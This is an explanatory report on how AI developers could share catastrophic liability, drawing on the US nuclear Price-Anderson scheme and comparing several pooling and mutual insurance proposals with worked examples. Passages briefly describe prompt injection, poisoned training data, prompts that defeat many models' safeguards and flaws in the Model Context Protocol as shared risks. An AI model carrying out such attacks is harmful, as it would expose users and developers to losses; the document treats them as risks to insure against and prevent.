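The Act also requires reactor owners to assume all liability for damages that courts award to the public for nuclear harm, an arrangement lawyers call channelling. Unlike in an ordinary lawsuit, the victims' compensation therefore doesn't depend on working out whether a valve maker, a contractor or the operator should pay.

After a severe release of radiation, operators must also give up most of their legal defences. They cannot avoid paying by showing that they took reasonable care or that a victim was partly at fault. They also cannot object that a lawsuit came too late if the victim sued within three years of discovering the injury and its cause. Operators keep some defences, for example against people who injured themselves intentionally or failed to take reasonable steps to limit their losses. Victims must still show that the accident caused their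 injuries, which may be difficult for illnesses with many possible causes, such as cancer.

Federal courts can take over claims from state courts, so one district court can handle all the lawsuits over a nuclear accident. Ordinary US property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so a family with a contaminated house could not claim on its home insurance.

In return, the law caps the companies' combined liability at about $16.3 billion, the sum of the first layer and the maximum retrospective premiums and surcharge. The waivers of legal defences, which make it easier for victims to collect, also apply only up to this cap. A pool of AI developers could agree by contract to share losses, but the contract alone could not stop victims from suing for more than the pool covers.

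### What the scheme has paid

No US nuclear accident has cost enough to require a retrospective premium. The largest claims came from Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down in 1979. Insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and reimbursed more than 600 people and families for lost wages. They later settled a class action by residents, and the last litigation ended in 2003.

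The total came to about $71 million, which Arceneaux and colleagues divide into $42 million of compensation and $29 million of expenses. The accident used about half of the first layer, which was $160 million in 1979 according to Arceneaux and colleagues and $140 million according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Across 243 alleged incidents between 1957 and 2018, the insurers paid about $522 million in claims and expenses, slightly more than today's limit for one site.

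Experience therefore shows that the first layer can pay victims quickly after a moderate accident, but there is much less evidence about the second layer. Operators have accepted the obligation to pay retrospective premiums for about half a century, but none has had to find the money after an accident, when its revenue might also have fallen because regulators had shut similar reactors.

### Is the limit on liability a subsidy?

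Critics argue that the limit lets nuclear companies avoid paying for the worst accidents they might cause, and so subsidises nuclear power. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors released radiation, suggests how far damage could exceed the limit. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damage to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues give a total of more than $200 billion.

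The Congressional Research Service calculates that US cover for a similar accident would be $47.8 billion, because operators would owe a separate set of premiums for each of the three reactors. At least $42 billion of the damage would still be above the limit. However, the model policy allows harm from releases at more than one reactor to count as a single "common nuclear occurrence". If the three releases counted as one accident, the limit would be only $16.3 billion. A pool for AI would also have to define whether thousands of separate losses caused by one faulty model count as one accident.

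The yearly value of the subsidy depends on how likely such accidents are. Arceneaux and colleagues put the probability of an accident that damages a reactor's core at 0.05 over ten years, apparently for all US reactors together. If one in ten of these accidents caused $100 billion of damage to the public, the chance of such a disaster would be 0.05% a year. About $84 billion of the damage would be above the limit, so the expected uncovered damage would be $42 million a year, or about $440,000 per reactor. If half of the accidents were that bad, it would be $2.2 million per reactor. The one-in-ten and one-half proportions are invented, and an insurer would charge more than the expected loss for such an unpredictable risk, but the example shows why people who agree about the law can disagree widely about the size of the subsidy.

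Supporters reply that victims have an assured source of money, whereas ordinary lawsuits might pay them later or not at all. Arceneaux and colleagues add that the Act has achieved its aims at "negligible cost" to the public. This is a weak answer to the critics because it covers only what taxpayers have paid so far. A guarantee can be valuable even if nobody has yet needed it, and the industry still considers the liability limit essential for building new reactors.

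The argument about victims is stronger. Without the Act, a company that owned a single reactor might go bankrupt after paying only a few billion dollars. The victims of a $10 billion accident would be better off with the scheme, which would cover the whole loss. The limit reduces what victims receive only when the responsible companies could otherwise have paid more than $16.3 billion. But the limit also leaves a very large company with less to lose from a catastrophe, so the scheme can improve compensation and still subsidise the industry.

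### The operators' own mutual

Reactor operators also belong to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers damage to their own plants and some of the income they lose while a plant is shut. It is separate from the Price-Anderson layers, which compensate the public. After Three Mile Island, the NRC began to require insurance for stabilising and decontaminating a damaged reactor and its site. The minimum coverage is now $1.06 billion per site, and only NEIL provides this insurance.

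NEIL works more like a shipowners' club than the second layer does. It collects premiums and holds capital in advance, aiming to have enough to pay for two losses at the full policy limit. If its funds fall short, it can stop distributing money to its members and bill each of them for up to ten times its annual premium, according to the rating agency AM Best. A member that pays $2 million a year could owe up to $20 million more. NEIL has never used this power. It requires members either to provide collateral or to keep an investment-grade credit rating, which means that a rating agency considers them fairly unlikely to default.

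NEIL also employs nuclear engineers and works with its members to prevent losses, and the industry has a separate inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Even without shared liability, members have a strong interest in preventing losses, because an operator that neglects safety risks destroying its own reactor. Cleaning up the damaged reactor at Three Mile Island took about twelve years and cost $973 million, nearly fourteen times what insurers paid for the public's claims and the legal expenses. An AI developer, by contrast, could cause great harm to other people while its own data centres and models remained intact.

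## What arrangements have been proposed for AI developers?

Like US reactor operators, AI developers could share losses by paying after an accident or by funding a mutual in advance. One proposal is a law requiring every frontier developer to pay if any of them caused a catastrophe it could not pay for. Others would have the developers form a mutual, which could require safety measures as a condition of cover. Two more would set up pools mainly for smaller, more frequent losses.

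### A bill after the disaster

When an insurer fails in the United States, state guaranty funds collect money from the surviving insurers to pay the failed company's policyholders. In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, Friedman (2025) proposes a similar law for AI. If a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest between them.

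Under Friedman's proposal, no developer could opt out, and none would pay anything until a disaster happened. Victims would still have to win their case first, because the law would change who pays a judgment but not who is liable. Any commercial insurance would pay before rival developers did. Friedman accepts that developers would have little reason to fear the cost if courts rarely held any of them liable.

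He discusses several points at which the rivals could start to pay. For the developer in the opening example, which owes $200 billion and can pay $50 billion, they would work like this:

- **Exhaustion:** the developer pays all $50 billion, and its rivals owe the other $150 billion.
- **A fixed sum:** if the law sets the sum at $20 billion, the developer pays that much and its rivals owe $180 billion.
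- **A share of what the developer can pay:** at 60%, the developer pays $30 billion and its rivals owe $170 billion.
- **Discretion:** a government authority decides in each case when the rivals must contribute.

Exhaustion takes as much as possible from the responsible firm, so Friedman considers it the cleanest protection against moral hazard. But he worries about bankrupting a developer that might be close to a safety breakthrough, since its staff and technology could pass to less scrupulous or foreign competitors. He suggests, among other options, making exhaustion the rule and allowing exceptions for such cases.

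Officials would find that exception hard to apply, because most frontier developers could claim to be close to an important safety discovery, and officials would have to assess the claim just after the company had caused a disaster. Bankruptcy also doesn't have to end a company's research. US courts often let a bankrupt company keep operating while its creditors replace the shareholders as owners, so the laboratory could survive even if the shareholders who profited from its risks lost their stakes.

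If rivals start paying before the responsible firm has run out of money, Friedman proposes treating their payments as loans to reduce the moral hazard. With the $20 billion trigger, the developer in the example would keep $30 billion but owe its rivals $180 billion. It could repay them only if it later earned enormous profits, so the loan would do more to deter a company that expected to recover than one that expected to collapse. He also suggests denying government grants and legal safe harbours to any company whose accident triggers the payments.

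### Dividing the bill

Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was. In *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs*, Friedman suggests estimating this with a formula based on the computing power a developer uses, its revenue from AI products and the number of parameters in its models (the internal numbers adjusted during training). Friedman's precedent is the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which charges US banks for deposit insurance using formulas that combine measures of their finances and risk.

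The measure used to set each company's share could shift billions of dollars from one company to another. Suppose two rivals must split a $10 billion bill, and one has three times the other's revenue but uses the same amount of compute. They would owe $7.5 billion and $2.5 billion if shares were proportional to revenue, but $5 billion each if shares were proportional to compute.

Friedman wants safer companies to owe less, but his three measures mostly reflect size. In economists' terms, the formula discourages activity without rewarding care. A developer would owe less if it trained smaller models or sold less, but spending an extra $1 billion on testing would not reduce what it owed.

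Discouraging activity may still be useful. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that competition probably leads developers to release products too quickly and too widely, and to take too little care. Charges based on scale would make them pay for some of the risk that comes from growth. But this benefit is smaller than the one Friedman wants. To reward care, the formula would need the results of tests or inspections, and someone would need the power to carry them out.

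Friedman leaves the companies to agree on audits and safety practices themselves. He expects the threat of shared costs to persuade them to do so, and to share tools that detect and restrain dangerous behaviour by AI systems. His proposed statute could include an antitrust exemption to remove doubts about such agreements.

He also expects some developers to form voluntary mutuals to protect themselves from the bill. These could offer basic cover to companies that met minimum safety standards, and additional cover to those that exceeded them. For example, a developer might get $1 billion of cover for passing a standard set of tests and another $1 billion for giving outside auditors access to its unreleased models.

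### Compulsory insurance that favours a mutual

Trout, who now works for the AI insurance start-up AIUC (the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company), would require developers to have insurance before any accident. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, had already argued from the history of nuclear power that lawmakers should assign liability for AI clearly and make insurance compulsory. His 2025 article designs the requirement so that developers would have good reason to form a mutual. He calls this design "narrow, deep and restrictive":

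- It is narrow because it applies only to the few developers at the frontier, and only to specific catastrophic risks.
- It is deep because each developer needs at least about $2 billion of cover. The insurer cannot exclude harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, failures of critical infrastructure, or systemic damage by widely used AI agents.
- It is restrictive because the insurer needs a strong financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, and cannot be a pure captive.

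Commercial insurers would probably not sell this cover, though Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer up to several hundred million dollars of it, at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit. At those rates, $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. The same amount of ordinary cyber insurance would typically cost $150,000 to $1.5 million. Trout expects the market to fail for limits much above $500 million.

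The developers would then have to create an insurer together. To speed this up, Trout proposes that the government threaten to set up a joint underwriting association, in which insurance companies would provide the cover collectively and could be compelled to take part. He expects cover from the association to cost developers substantially more than cover from a mutual, which would return any surplus to them. The government would need to have the association ready before the insurance requirement took effect, because Trout does not want a lack of insurance to halt AI development.

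Trout contrasts this plan with a broader requirement for many AI companies to carry about $100 million of cover each. He thinks insurers would compete to sell such policies, but would wait to learn about the risk from claims and would exclude catastrophes if the law let them. The largest developers would use their own captive insurers, which are unlikely to demand precautions that the developers do not already want.

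A new mutual might struggle to meet Trout's conditions. Suppose five developers each paid an annual premium of 8% of a $2 billion limit. The mutual would collect $800 million a year, and would need two and a half years without claims or expenses to save enough to pay one claim at the full limit. It would need capital from its members or a lot of reinsurance to earn an A rating at the start.

Friedman would also take the responsible firm's money first and its rivals' money afterwards, whereas under Trout's plan the mutual would pay the first $2 billion, apart from any retention, and the developer would owe the rest. If a developer with $50 billion in assets caused $1 billion of damage, its victims could collect the full amount without the mutual, so the mutual's payment would mainly help the developer's shareholders. Victims would get more money only if the damage exceeded what the developer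 could pay. The case for Trout's plan therefore depends much more on the safety conditions the mutual would impose than on the compensation it would provide.

### What the mutual could demand

Like a shipowners' club, a mutual of AI developers could make cover depend on particular precautions, such as protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email to make an AI agent misbehave. Trout accepts that insurers will find it hard to price one developer's technological risk against another's, but says they can still insist on good practices, as cyber insurers did when they required customers to add a second login check.

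The mutual might also judge the risks better than an outside insurer. Trout suggests that developers could lend it their engineers, as the nuclear industry has done. The law could also require the mutual to search systematically for new threats. The mutual would have the most power over its members if insurance were compulsory, because a developer that lost its cover could not legally carry on as before.

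In a September 2026 article, Trout, Kvist and Dattani called for incident reviews and pooled safety research. They argue that liability law is inadequate because courts are slow and poorly equipped to deal with AI, and because most cases end in settlements drafted by lawyers. A settlement can compensate a victim without anyone finding out what went wrong or how to prevent it. A mutual's incident review could investigate both.

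However, an honest review might also help the victims' lawyers. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that companies sometimes suppress investigation findings because they could serve as evidence of negligence. The paper recommends changing court disclosure rules to encourage learning from accidents. If those rules kept a mutual's reviews confidential, engineers could speak more freely, but victims might lose the evidence they needed to prove their case.

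Pooled safety research has a precedent in the car industry. According to Transformer's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, US insurers set up the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in 1959. It rated how well cars protected people in crashes, and it lobbied for airbags. Insurers gained from safer cars no matter who made them, but an AI mutual would belong to the developers, who might be less willing to publish research that made their own products look dangerous.

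Trout's 2025 article argues that negligence law could also give a mutual reason to hold back the safety research that its supporters want it to fund. Under negligence law, a developer is liable only if it failed to take reasonable care, and courts often judge this by comparing it with the rest of the industry. If research showed that a better safeguard was practical, every member without it could look negligent, so an insurer that covered the whole industry might prefer to keep standards where they were. Trout favours strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The insurer would then save money by preventing accidents, whatever the usual standard was.

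### Who would pay above the mutual's limit

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* proposes a mutual that AI developers would own as a group captive, insuring each other against catastrophic risks. It would be one part of a larger tower of cover. Commercial insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise and some money, but Trout and colleagues do not expect them to supply most of the cover.

Catastrophe bonds could add a little more cover. Investors put money into a trust and receive high interest, but they lose some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens. A claim on such a bond is secure because the trust already holds the cash. This also makes the bonds expensive, and they provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. To price a bond for AI catastrophes, investors would need much of the same testing and risk assessment as an insurer.

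The paper also considers a layer of residual liability like Friedman's, in which the rest of the industry would pay what the responsible firm could not. The government would cover losses above the private layers. Trout and colleagues treat disasters costing more than $50 billion as practically uninsurable in ordinary private markets. They call their discussion of catastrophic cover preliminary, and the proportions in their hypothetical tower are illustrative.

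In return for its promise, the government could demand better security, more openness about AI models, or a share of the premiums. It could also give the mutual a summary of results from its classified tests of whether a model can help people build weapons or carry out cyberattacks. No private insurer could obtain this information on its own, and it would be directly relevant to the price of cover.

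Trout and colleagues cite the Price-Anderson Act as a precedent for the government paying the third layer. But the Act does not firmly commit the government to pay for losses above the industry's limit. Such a commitment for AI catastrophes would go further and could expose taxpayers to much larger losses. They also cite evidence that the US government's support for terrorism insurance, which they call a straight subsidy, has weakened insured firms' incentives to take care.

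*Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, April 2025) proposes three layers of cover. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance, an industry-run pool would absorb recurring losses that fell short of a catastrophe, and federally backed reinsurance would pay for rare extreme events. Its models include US government support for crop, flood and terrorism insurance, as well as the nuclear scheme.

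Stetler's plan would reverse part of the nuclear arrangement, in which operators share catastrophic losses. Rival developers would share routine losses, and the government would cover disasters. A catastrophe would be less likely to bankrupt several developers at once, but each developer would have less to lose from a rival's catastrophe and so less financial reason to monitor that rival. The pressure for safety would have to come mainly from the conditions that insurers and the government set. Stetler intends these conditions to require safety practices for cover and to adapt as the technology changes.

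### Pools that include AI users

Afroze would organise pools by the way people use AI, starting with finance, healthcare and human resources. The companies that sell AI systems and the organisations that use them would both have to join once they reached a certain size. Suggested thresholds include 10,000 employment decisions a year for an organisation that uses AI to make them, and 100,000 credit applications a year for a seller whose systems process them. A frontier developer that sold directly to all three sectors could belong to all three pools, along with many of its customers.

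Unlike a mutual of developers, a pool with this membership would let victims claim directly from it without having to prove fault or work out whether the developer or its customer was responsible. The pool could pay fixed amounts for common kinds of harm. It would then seek repayment from any member whose negligence or rule-breaking had caused the failure, such as a vendor that had concealed a known flaw.

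Afroze's illustrative limits follow those of the shipowners' clubs. Each pool would pay the first $50 million of a claim, all the pools would share the part between $50 million and $500 million, and reinsurers would pay above that. If a hiring system wrongly rejected 20,000 applicants and the pool's payment scale gave each of them $5,000, the human resources pool would pay $50 million of the $100 million total, and all the pools would share the other $50 million. If a medical system caused $800 million of harm, the healthcare pool would pay the first $50 million, all the pools would share the next $450 million, and reinsurers would pay the remaining $300 million.

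Members would pay more if their systems affected more people, and less if they had good safety practices. Basic requirements could include written test procedures, human checks on important decisions and a system for reporting incidents. Members with outside audits or continuous monitoring could pay less, and the pool could suspend cover for members that didn't meet the basic requirements. But unless the law also stopped suspended members from using their AI systems, there might be no pool to pay new victims.

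The three pools would also be less independent than they look. One general-purpose model could screen job applicants, assess loans and help doctors, so a single fault could lead to large claims in every sector in the same month. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Reinsurance for the top layer is also doubtful, since reinsurers do not currently sell nearly as much AI cover as Afroze's proposal needs.

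Afroze would let the pools begin voluntarily, perhaps in finance, then make membership compulsory over several years. The plan also includes protection from antitrust law. The plan is better suited to frequent harms with identifiable victims, such as discrimination by a hiring system, than to an accident at a frontier developer that costs hundreds of billions of dollars.

### Paying before or after

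The table compares the five detailed proposals.

| Proposal | Members | Who pays, in order | What members owe | Main means of improving safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stetler, April 2025 | Frontier developers | Private insurers and an industry pool, with federal reinsurance for catastrophes | Premiums and a share of recurring losses | Conditions for receiving cover |
| Friedman, October 2025 | All frontier developers, by law | The responsible firm, then its rivals | A bill after a disaster, based on compute, parameters and revenue | Fear of the bill, leading to private agreements |
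| Trout, December 2025 | The few developers at the frontier, by law | A mutual or joint association up to about $2 billion, then the responsible firm | Premiums in advance, based on risk as far as the insurer can judge it | Conditions of cover, pricing and refusal |
| Afroze, 2026 | Vendors and users of AI in each sector, eventually by law | One pool to $50 million, all pools to $500 million, then reinsurers | Contributions based on scale and safety practices | Safety tiers, audits and suspension |
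| Trout and colleagues, July 2026 | Frontier developers | Private layers that include a mutual, then the government | Premiums to an insurer that they own | Shared standards, research and peer pressure |

The September article by Trout, Kvist and Dattani has the same kind of members as the July paper and adds the review of incidents.

The two most different proposals are a mutual that developers choose to form and fund in advance, and a charge that the law requires them to pay after a disaster. The mutual has some cash ready when victims need it. The charge lets developers use their money until a disaster happens, but they may all be short of cash at that point.

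The arrangements also differ in the power they give to check a developer's safety. Before it sells a policy, a mutual can ask to see a developer's test results and refuse cover if the developer says no. The prospect of a bill under Friedman's law gives rivals a reason to want the same information, but no right to obtain it. If one developer suspected another of skipping its tests for dangerous behaviour, and both belonged to a mutual, their contract might allow an inspection. Under Friedman's law alone, the first developer could request an inspection but not require one.

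A voluntary mutual has no power over a company that refuses to join, and the most reckless developer may be the one that stays out. A law could instead bill all developers for a disaster caused by any one of them. The others might then try to persuade the reckless developer to accept inspections by offering it cheap cover or threatening to cut off some other form of cooperation.

The two arrangements could therefore work together. A charge set by law would give developers a reason to join a mutual, and the mutual would let them inspect each other. Friedman expects his law to have this effect, and Trout and colleagues include residual liability among their options. Trout's compulsory insurance falls between the two, because the law would require the cover but developers would decide whether to provide it through a mutual. Whether sharing losses would make them more careful is a separate question.

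### Who is making the proposals

Trout, Kvist and Dattani all work for AIUC. The company has backing from the Lloyd's insurance market, according to the Hindustan Times. Neely (2026), a technology consultant, says in a short post, *AIUC $40m*, that the company has raised $40 million and offers an insurance-backed security and reliability standard for AI agents. A compulsory insurance scheme or a large mutual would need people to write standards, test models and assess claims, work that is close to AIUC's business.

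Trout's 2025 article, which argues for a mutual, lists AIUC as his employer but says that the company did not fund the research. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative funded it. A note in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) adds that he finished the research before he joined AIUC. He has since developed the idea as an employee of the company.

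*Underwriting the Agent Economy* has three dozen authors. They include employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, which could join the mutual, and of the insurers QBE and Generali and the broker Aon, which could sell services to it. The paper says that authorship does not imply endorsement by an author's employer or, except in Trout's case, agreement with every claim.

These commercial interests matter most for claims that outsiders cannot easily check, such as the paper's prediction that AI cover with limits in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the insurance industry cooperates. They matter less for the argument that a captive will not discipline its own parent, which anyone can assess. It is also unclear which arrangement would suit AIUC best, since a mutual owned by the largest developers could become an important customer or a competitor.

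## How much could a pool of a few AI companies pay, and who would owe what?

After a disaster, a pool of AI developers could pay out only money that its members had promised and could still raise. A hypothetical pool, small enough that readers can check the arithmetic by hand, shows how much that might be.

### The example pool

The example pool has six frontier developers. Each has a 1% chance in any year of causing a disaster with a residual loss of $25 billion, the part that the responsible firm and its own insurers cannot pay. The other five members split that loss equally, so each pays $5 billion. No member can owe more than $5 billion in a year. These numbers are invented, not estimates of how likely or costly a real AI disaster would be.

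A 1% chance of a $5 billion bill costs $50 million a year on average. Each member has five rivals, so their possible failures cost it about $250 million a year. (The yearly cap brings this closer to $245 million, because a second disaster in the same year would not raise the bill.)

Members of different sizes might not want to split the bill equally. Let *R* be the residual loss and *wᵢ* the weight of member *i*, meaning the fraction of the loss that it must cover. The weights of the surviving members add up to 1. If *cᵢ* is the member's cap, then:

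bill for member *i* = the smaller of *wᵢ* × *R* and *cᵢ*

A member's expected yearly cost is each rival's chance of causing a disaster multiplied by the resulting bill, added up across all rivals.

The pool's capacity is the most it can pay. This also depends on *aᵢ*, the money that member *i* can actually raise after the disaster:

capacity = the sum, over all surviving members, of the smaller of *cᵢ* and *aᵢ*

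The example pool can therefore pay at most $25 billion. If one of the five survivors could raise only $1 billion, the maximum would be $21 billion.

A pool can also fail to cover a loss that is within its capacity. Suppose the residual loss is $20 billion, so each of the five survivors owes $4 billion, but one can pay only $1 billion. The pool collects $17 billion, although each of the other four could pay another $1 billion before reaching its cap. To collect the missing $3 billion, the members would need a rule that passes a defaulter's share to the others, which the US nuclear scheme does not have.

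### Four ways to divide the bill

The choice of weights can change a member's bill twentyfold. Suppose the six developers now differ in revenue, computing power and risk, and one of them, F, causes the $25 billion residual loss. F's yearly chance of causing it was 1%, which is still the average across all six. The table shows what the other five would owe without caps.

| Member | Yearly revenue | Share of the five's compute | Yearly chance of a disaster | Equal shares | By revenue | By compute | By risk |
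|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $40 billion | 20% | 0.5% | $5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| B | $30 billion | 40% | 1% | $5 billion | $7.5 billion | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| C | $20 billion | 20% | 0.5% | $5 billion | $5 billion | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| D | $8 billion | 10% | 1% | $5 billion | $2 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| E | $2 billion | 10% | 2% | $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $2.5 billion | $10 billion |

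Equal shares are easiest for the large companies to pay. A would owe about six and a half weeks of revenue, while E would owe two and a half years of revenue. Neither company could lower its bill by being safer.

With revenue weights, every member owes a quarter of its yearly revenue, so the pool has the best chance of collecting the money. E gains most from this rule, since it owes a twentieth of what A owes but is four times as likely to cause a disaster.

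Weighting the bills by compute moves the largest one from A to B, which earns less than A but uses twice as much computing power. B could lower its bill by training the same model more efficiently, without making the model any less dangerous.

Only risk weights base each member's share directly on the danger it poses. With them, A and C owe half what they would under equal shares, but E owes $10 billion, five times its yearly revenue. If E could pay only $1 billion, either the safer members would have to pay the other $9 billion or the victims would go without it.

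Risk weights are more practical if the pool charges premiums in advance. The six members' expected residual losses come to $1.5 billion a year. E accounts for a third of the risk, so its fair premium would be $500 million a year before expenses, compared with $125 million for A. E's premium would be a quarter of its revenue, which it might struggle to pay, but the pool would find that out before a disaster.

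Someone would still have to estimate each member's risk, and past disasters would be little help. A developer with a 2% yearly chance of causing one has about a two-in-three chance of causing none in twenty years. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes a Catastrophic Risk Index, based on independent assessments of developers' safety practices, to help set the price each developer pays for another kind of cover. A mutual could use a similar index to set its weights. Assessors might agree that E was riskier than A because it had skipped important tests, but they would have to guess whether it was twice or four times as risky.

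The size-based formula that Friedman suggests would avoid such guesses. But if it weighted revenue and compute equally, E would owe only $1.5 billion in this example, so a small, reckless developer would pay too little for its risk.

Each member's cap also needs to be high enough to cover its weighted share. If every member kept the $5 billion cap, the pool would collect the full $25 billion with equal shares, but only $20 billion with compute or risk weights and $17.5 billion with revenue weights. With revenue weights, A would need a cap of at least $10 billion to cover its share.

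### Why six members are too few

Insurance is most useful when it replaces a small chance of ruin with a fairly steady yearly cost. In the example pool, where all six members are alike, the cost would not be steady. Each member would owe nothing in about 95 years out of 100 and $5 billion, twenty times its average yearly cost, in each of the other five.

A pool of 6,000 members, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $25 million loss, would again have expected losses of $1.5 billion a year, but from about 60 separate events. If these were independent, about 19 years out of 20 would have between 45 and 75 of them. In those years, each member would pay roughly $190,000 to $310,000, which it could plan for.

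Adding a few more developers would not achieve this. With twelve similar members, a disaster would cost the eleven survivors about $2.3 billion each, but disasters would happen twice as often, so each member's average cost would still be $250 million a year. There may not be twelve suitable members, since Trout and colleagues note that insurance for frontier developers inherently has few customers.

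In a pool of six, each disaster also removes a sixth of the payers. A shipowners' club has thousands of contributors, so losing one makes little difference. The nuclear scheme is smaller, but it could still split $25 billion among 95 reactors at about $263 million each.

### When two members fail together

So far the disasters in these examples have been independent. Suppose two members use the same flawed safeguard, and attackers exploit it at both in the same week. Both companies run out of money, and their residual losses total $50 billion. The other four members owe at most $5 billion each, so the pool has $20 billion. Victims receive 40% of the residual loss, and the other $30 billion goes unpaid. If three members failed, the remaining three would have $15 billion, enough to cover 20% of the $75 billion in losses.

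The amount owed would depend heavily on how the cap was worded. If the cap applied to each disaster rather than each year, victims could argue that the two companies had caused separate disasters. If that argument succeeded, each surviving company would owe up to $10 billion, and the pool could pay $40 billion.

If the members' risks were independent, two or more would fail in the same year only about once every 700 years. If members were instead paired so that half of each one's disasters also ruined its partner, each would still have a 1% chance of failing, but the chance of a double failure would rise tenfold, to about 1.5% a year. The expected residual loss would stay at $1.5 billion a year, while the pool's expected payments would fall to $1.05 billion.

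When all members use the same safeguard, each member's expected cost falls from about $250 million a year to $175 million, because the cap limits what the surviving members owe when two members fail at once, and because members sometimes fail together instead of paying for each other. The victims bear the difference. A member that looked only at its own expected bill would therefore have little reason to worry about the shared safeguard.

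Trout and colleagues describe several ways a fault could affect many developers. Attackers could corrupt training data that several companies use, or find a prompt that defeats the safeguards of many models. They could also exploit a flaw in the Model Context Protocol, a widely used standard for connecting AI agents to other software. Three cloud companies provide roughly 60% of the computing, storage and networking that AI agents run on, so an attack on one could affect several developers' services.

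So far, researchers have demonstrated attacks on weaknesses common to all models only as proofs of concept, and none has caused a major loss. Developers also replace much of their software every few months, which gives a hidden flaw less time to do damage. But even without a technical fault, a single appeal court ruling could increase every developer's liability at once. Trout and colleagues say that unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring parts of the US insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

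### Why members might not be able to pay

A disaster at one developer may leave the others poorer too. Businesses might stop using AI agents, regulators might order companies to withdraw similar models, and investors might sell shares in every developer. Banks call this wrong-way risk, meaning that a company is least able to pay just when it owes the money.

Suppose a disaster leaves two of the five survivors in the example pool able to raise only $2 billion each. The other three pay $5 billion each, so the pool collects $19 billion of the $25 billion owed. All five might have looked able to pay when they signed the agreement.

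AI companies can lose value quickly even without a disaster. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), prospective investors thought in early October that Anthropic might be worth as much as $2 trillion. They lowered their estimates after a briefing on its finances, and lowered them again after the Nasdaq 100 fell 6.4% on 5 November, when they were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. Investors were worried about the cost and financing of the AI boom. An accident that killed people or shut down hospitals would give them a much stronger reason to sell.

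A lower share price makes a bill harder to pay. A member worth $500 billion could raise $5 billion by selling new shares equal to 1% of its value. If its value had fallen by 80%, it would have to sell 5%, and several rivals might be trying to sell shares at the same time. Even very large companies sometimes need outside money. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) describes Meta's plan to raise up to $95 billion in equity.

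Revenue could also fall quickly. Most of Anthropic's customers pay for what they use, and its five largest accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). Customers who pay by usage can cut their spending by using the models less. After an accident at one developer, some might move to a rival, which would help that rival pay its share. But if customers lost trust in AI agents generally, every member's revenue would fall.

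Developers may also own shares in each other. Google and Microsoft bought shares in Anthropic's private placement, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). If Google and Anthropic belonged to the same pool and Anthropic failed, Google would lose money on its shares and owe part of the residual loss.

The nuclear operators' own mutual protects itself by requiring each member to have an investment-grade credit rating or provide collateral. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in November that the company hoped to be investment grade "at some point in the future", so it would have to provide collateral for now under the same rule. Other members' good ratings would not fully protect an AI pool, because rating agencies could downgrade those members soon after a disaster.

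### Making the promises more secure

The table shows illustrative costs for several ways to make the example pool's money more certain. The interest rates and bank fees are assumptions.

| Method | Amount secured | Illustrative cost to the whole pool | Money available soon after a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance funding | $25 billion | $2 billion a year in lost returns | All of it |
| Letters of credit | $5 billion per member | $450 million a year in fees | All of it, if the letters are still in force |
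| Five yearly instalments | None | $3 billion in interest after a disaster, if the pool borrows to pay victims at once | $5 billion without borrowing |
| Reinsurance | Perhaps $500 million | At least $30 million a year | Most of it, unless reinsurers dispute the claim |
| Catastrophe bonds | Perhaps $500 million | $150 million to $210 million a year | All of it, once the agreed trigger occurs |

Advance funding is the most secure option. Each of the six members, including any that later caused a disaster, would pay about $4.2 billion into a fund beforehand. If two members failed together, their contributions would already be in the fund, so it could pay $25 billion of the $50 billion loss instead of $20 billion.

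The fund would have to hold safe investments. If these earned 4% a year while the members could earn 12% by investing in their own businesses, the fund would cost them 8% of $25 billion, or $2 billion a year, though they would still own the money if no disaster happened. They could instead pay in $250 million each a year, but the fund would take almost seventeen years to reach $25 billion, ignoring interest and losses.

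With a letter of credit, a bank promises to pay if the member does not. The member would then owe the bank instead, so the pool would no longer bear the credit risk. At a fee of 1.5%, each member would pay $75 million a year for a $5 billion letter. A cautious bank might demand cash as security, which would make the letter almost as costly as advance funding. It might also refuse to renew the letter when AI companies were already in trouble, so the pool would need the right to draw the money before the letter expired.

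Paying in instalments costs nothing before a disaster and makes each bill easier to pay. But if each of the five survivors paid $1 billion at once and $1 billion in each of the next four years, the pool would have only $5 billion for victims at the start. Borrowing the other $20 billion at 6% and repaying it from the instalments would cost about $3 billion in interest. The victims, or the lender, would also depend on the members' payments for another four years. Instalments do little to reduce the risk that a member will fail, and one that collapsed after two payments would leave $3 billion unpaid.

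Reinsurance brings in money from outside the AI industry. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) calls captives and similar shared arrangements the next plausible private mechanism for sectors whose members face similar AI risks, because the members could bear routine losses themselves and buy reinsurance for larger ones. The shipowners' clubs work this way. Frontier developers are similar enough for such an arrangement, but that similarity also makes them more likely to fail at the same time, and reinsurers sell little of the cover they would need.

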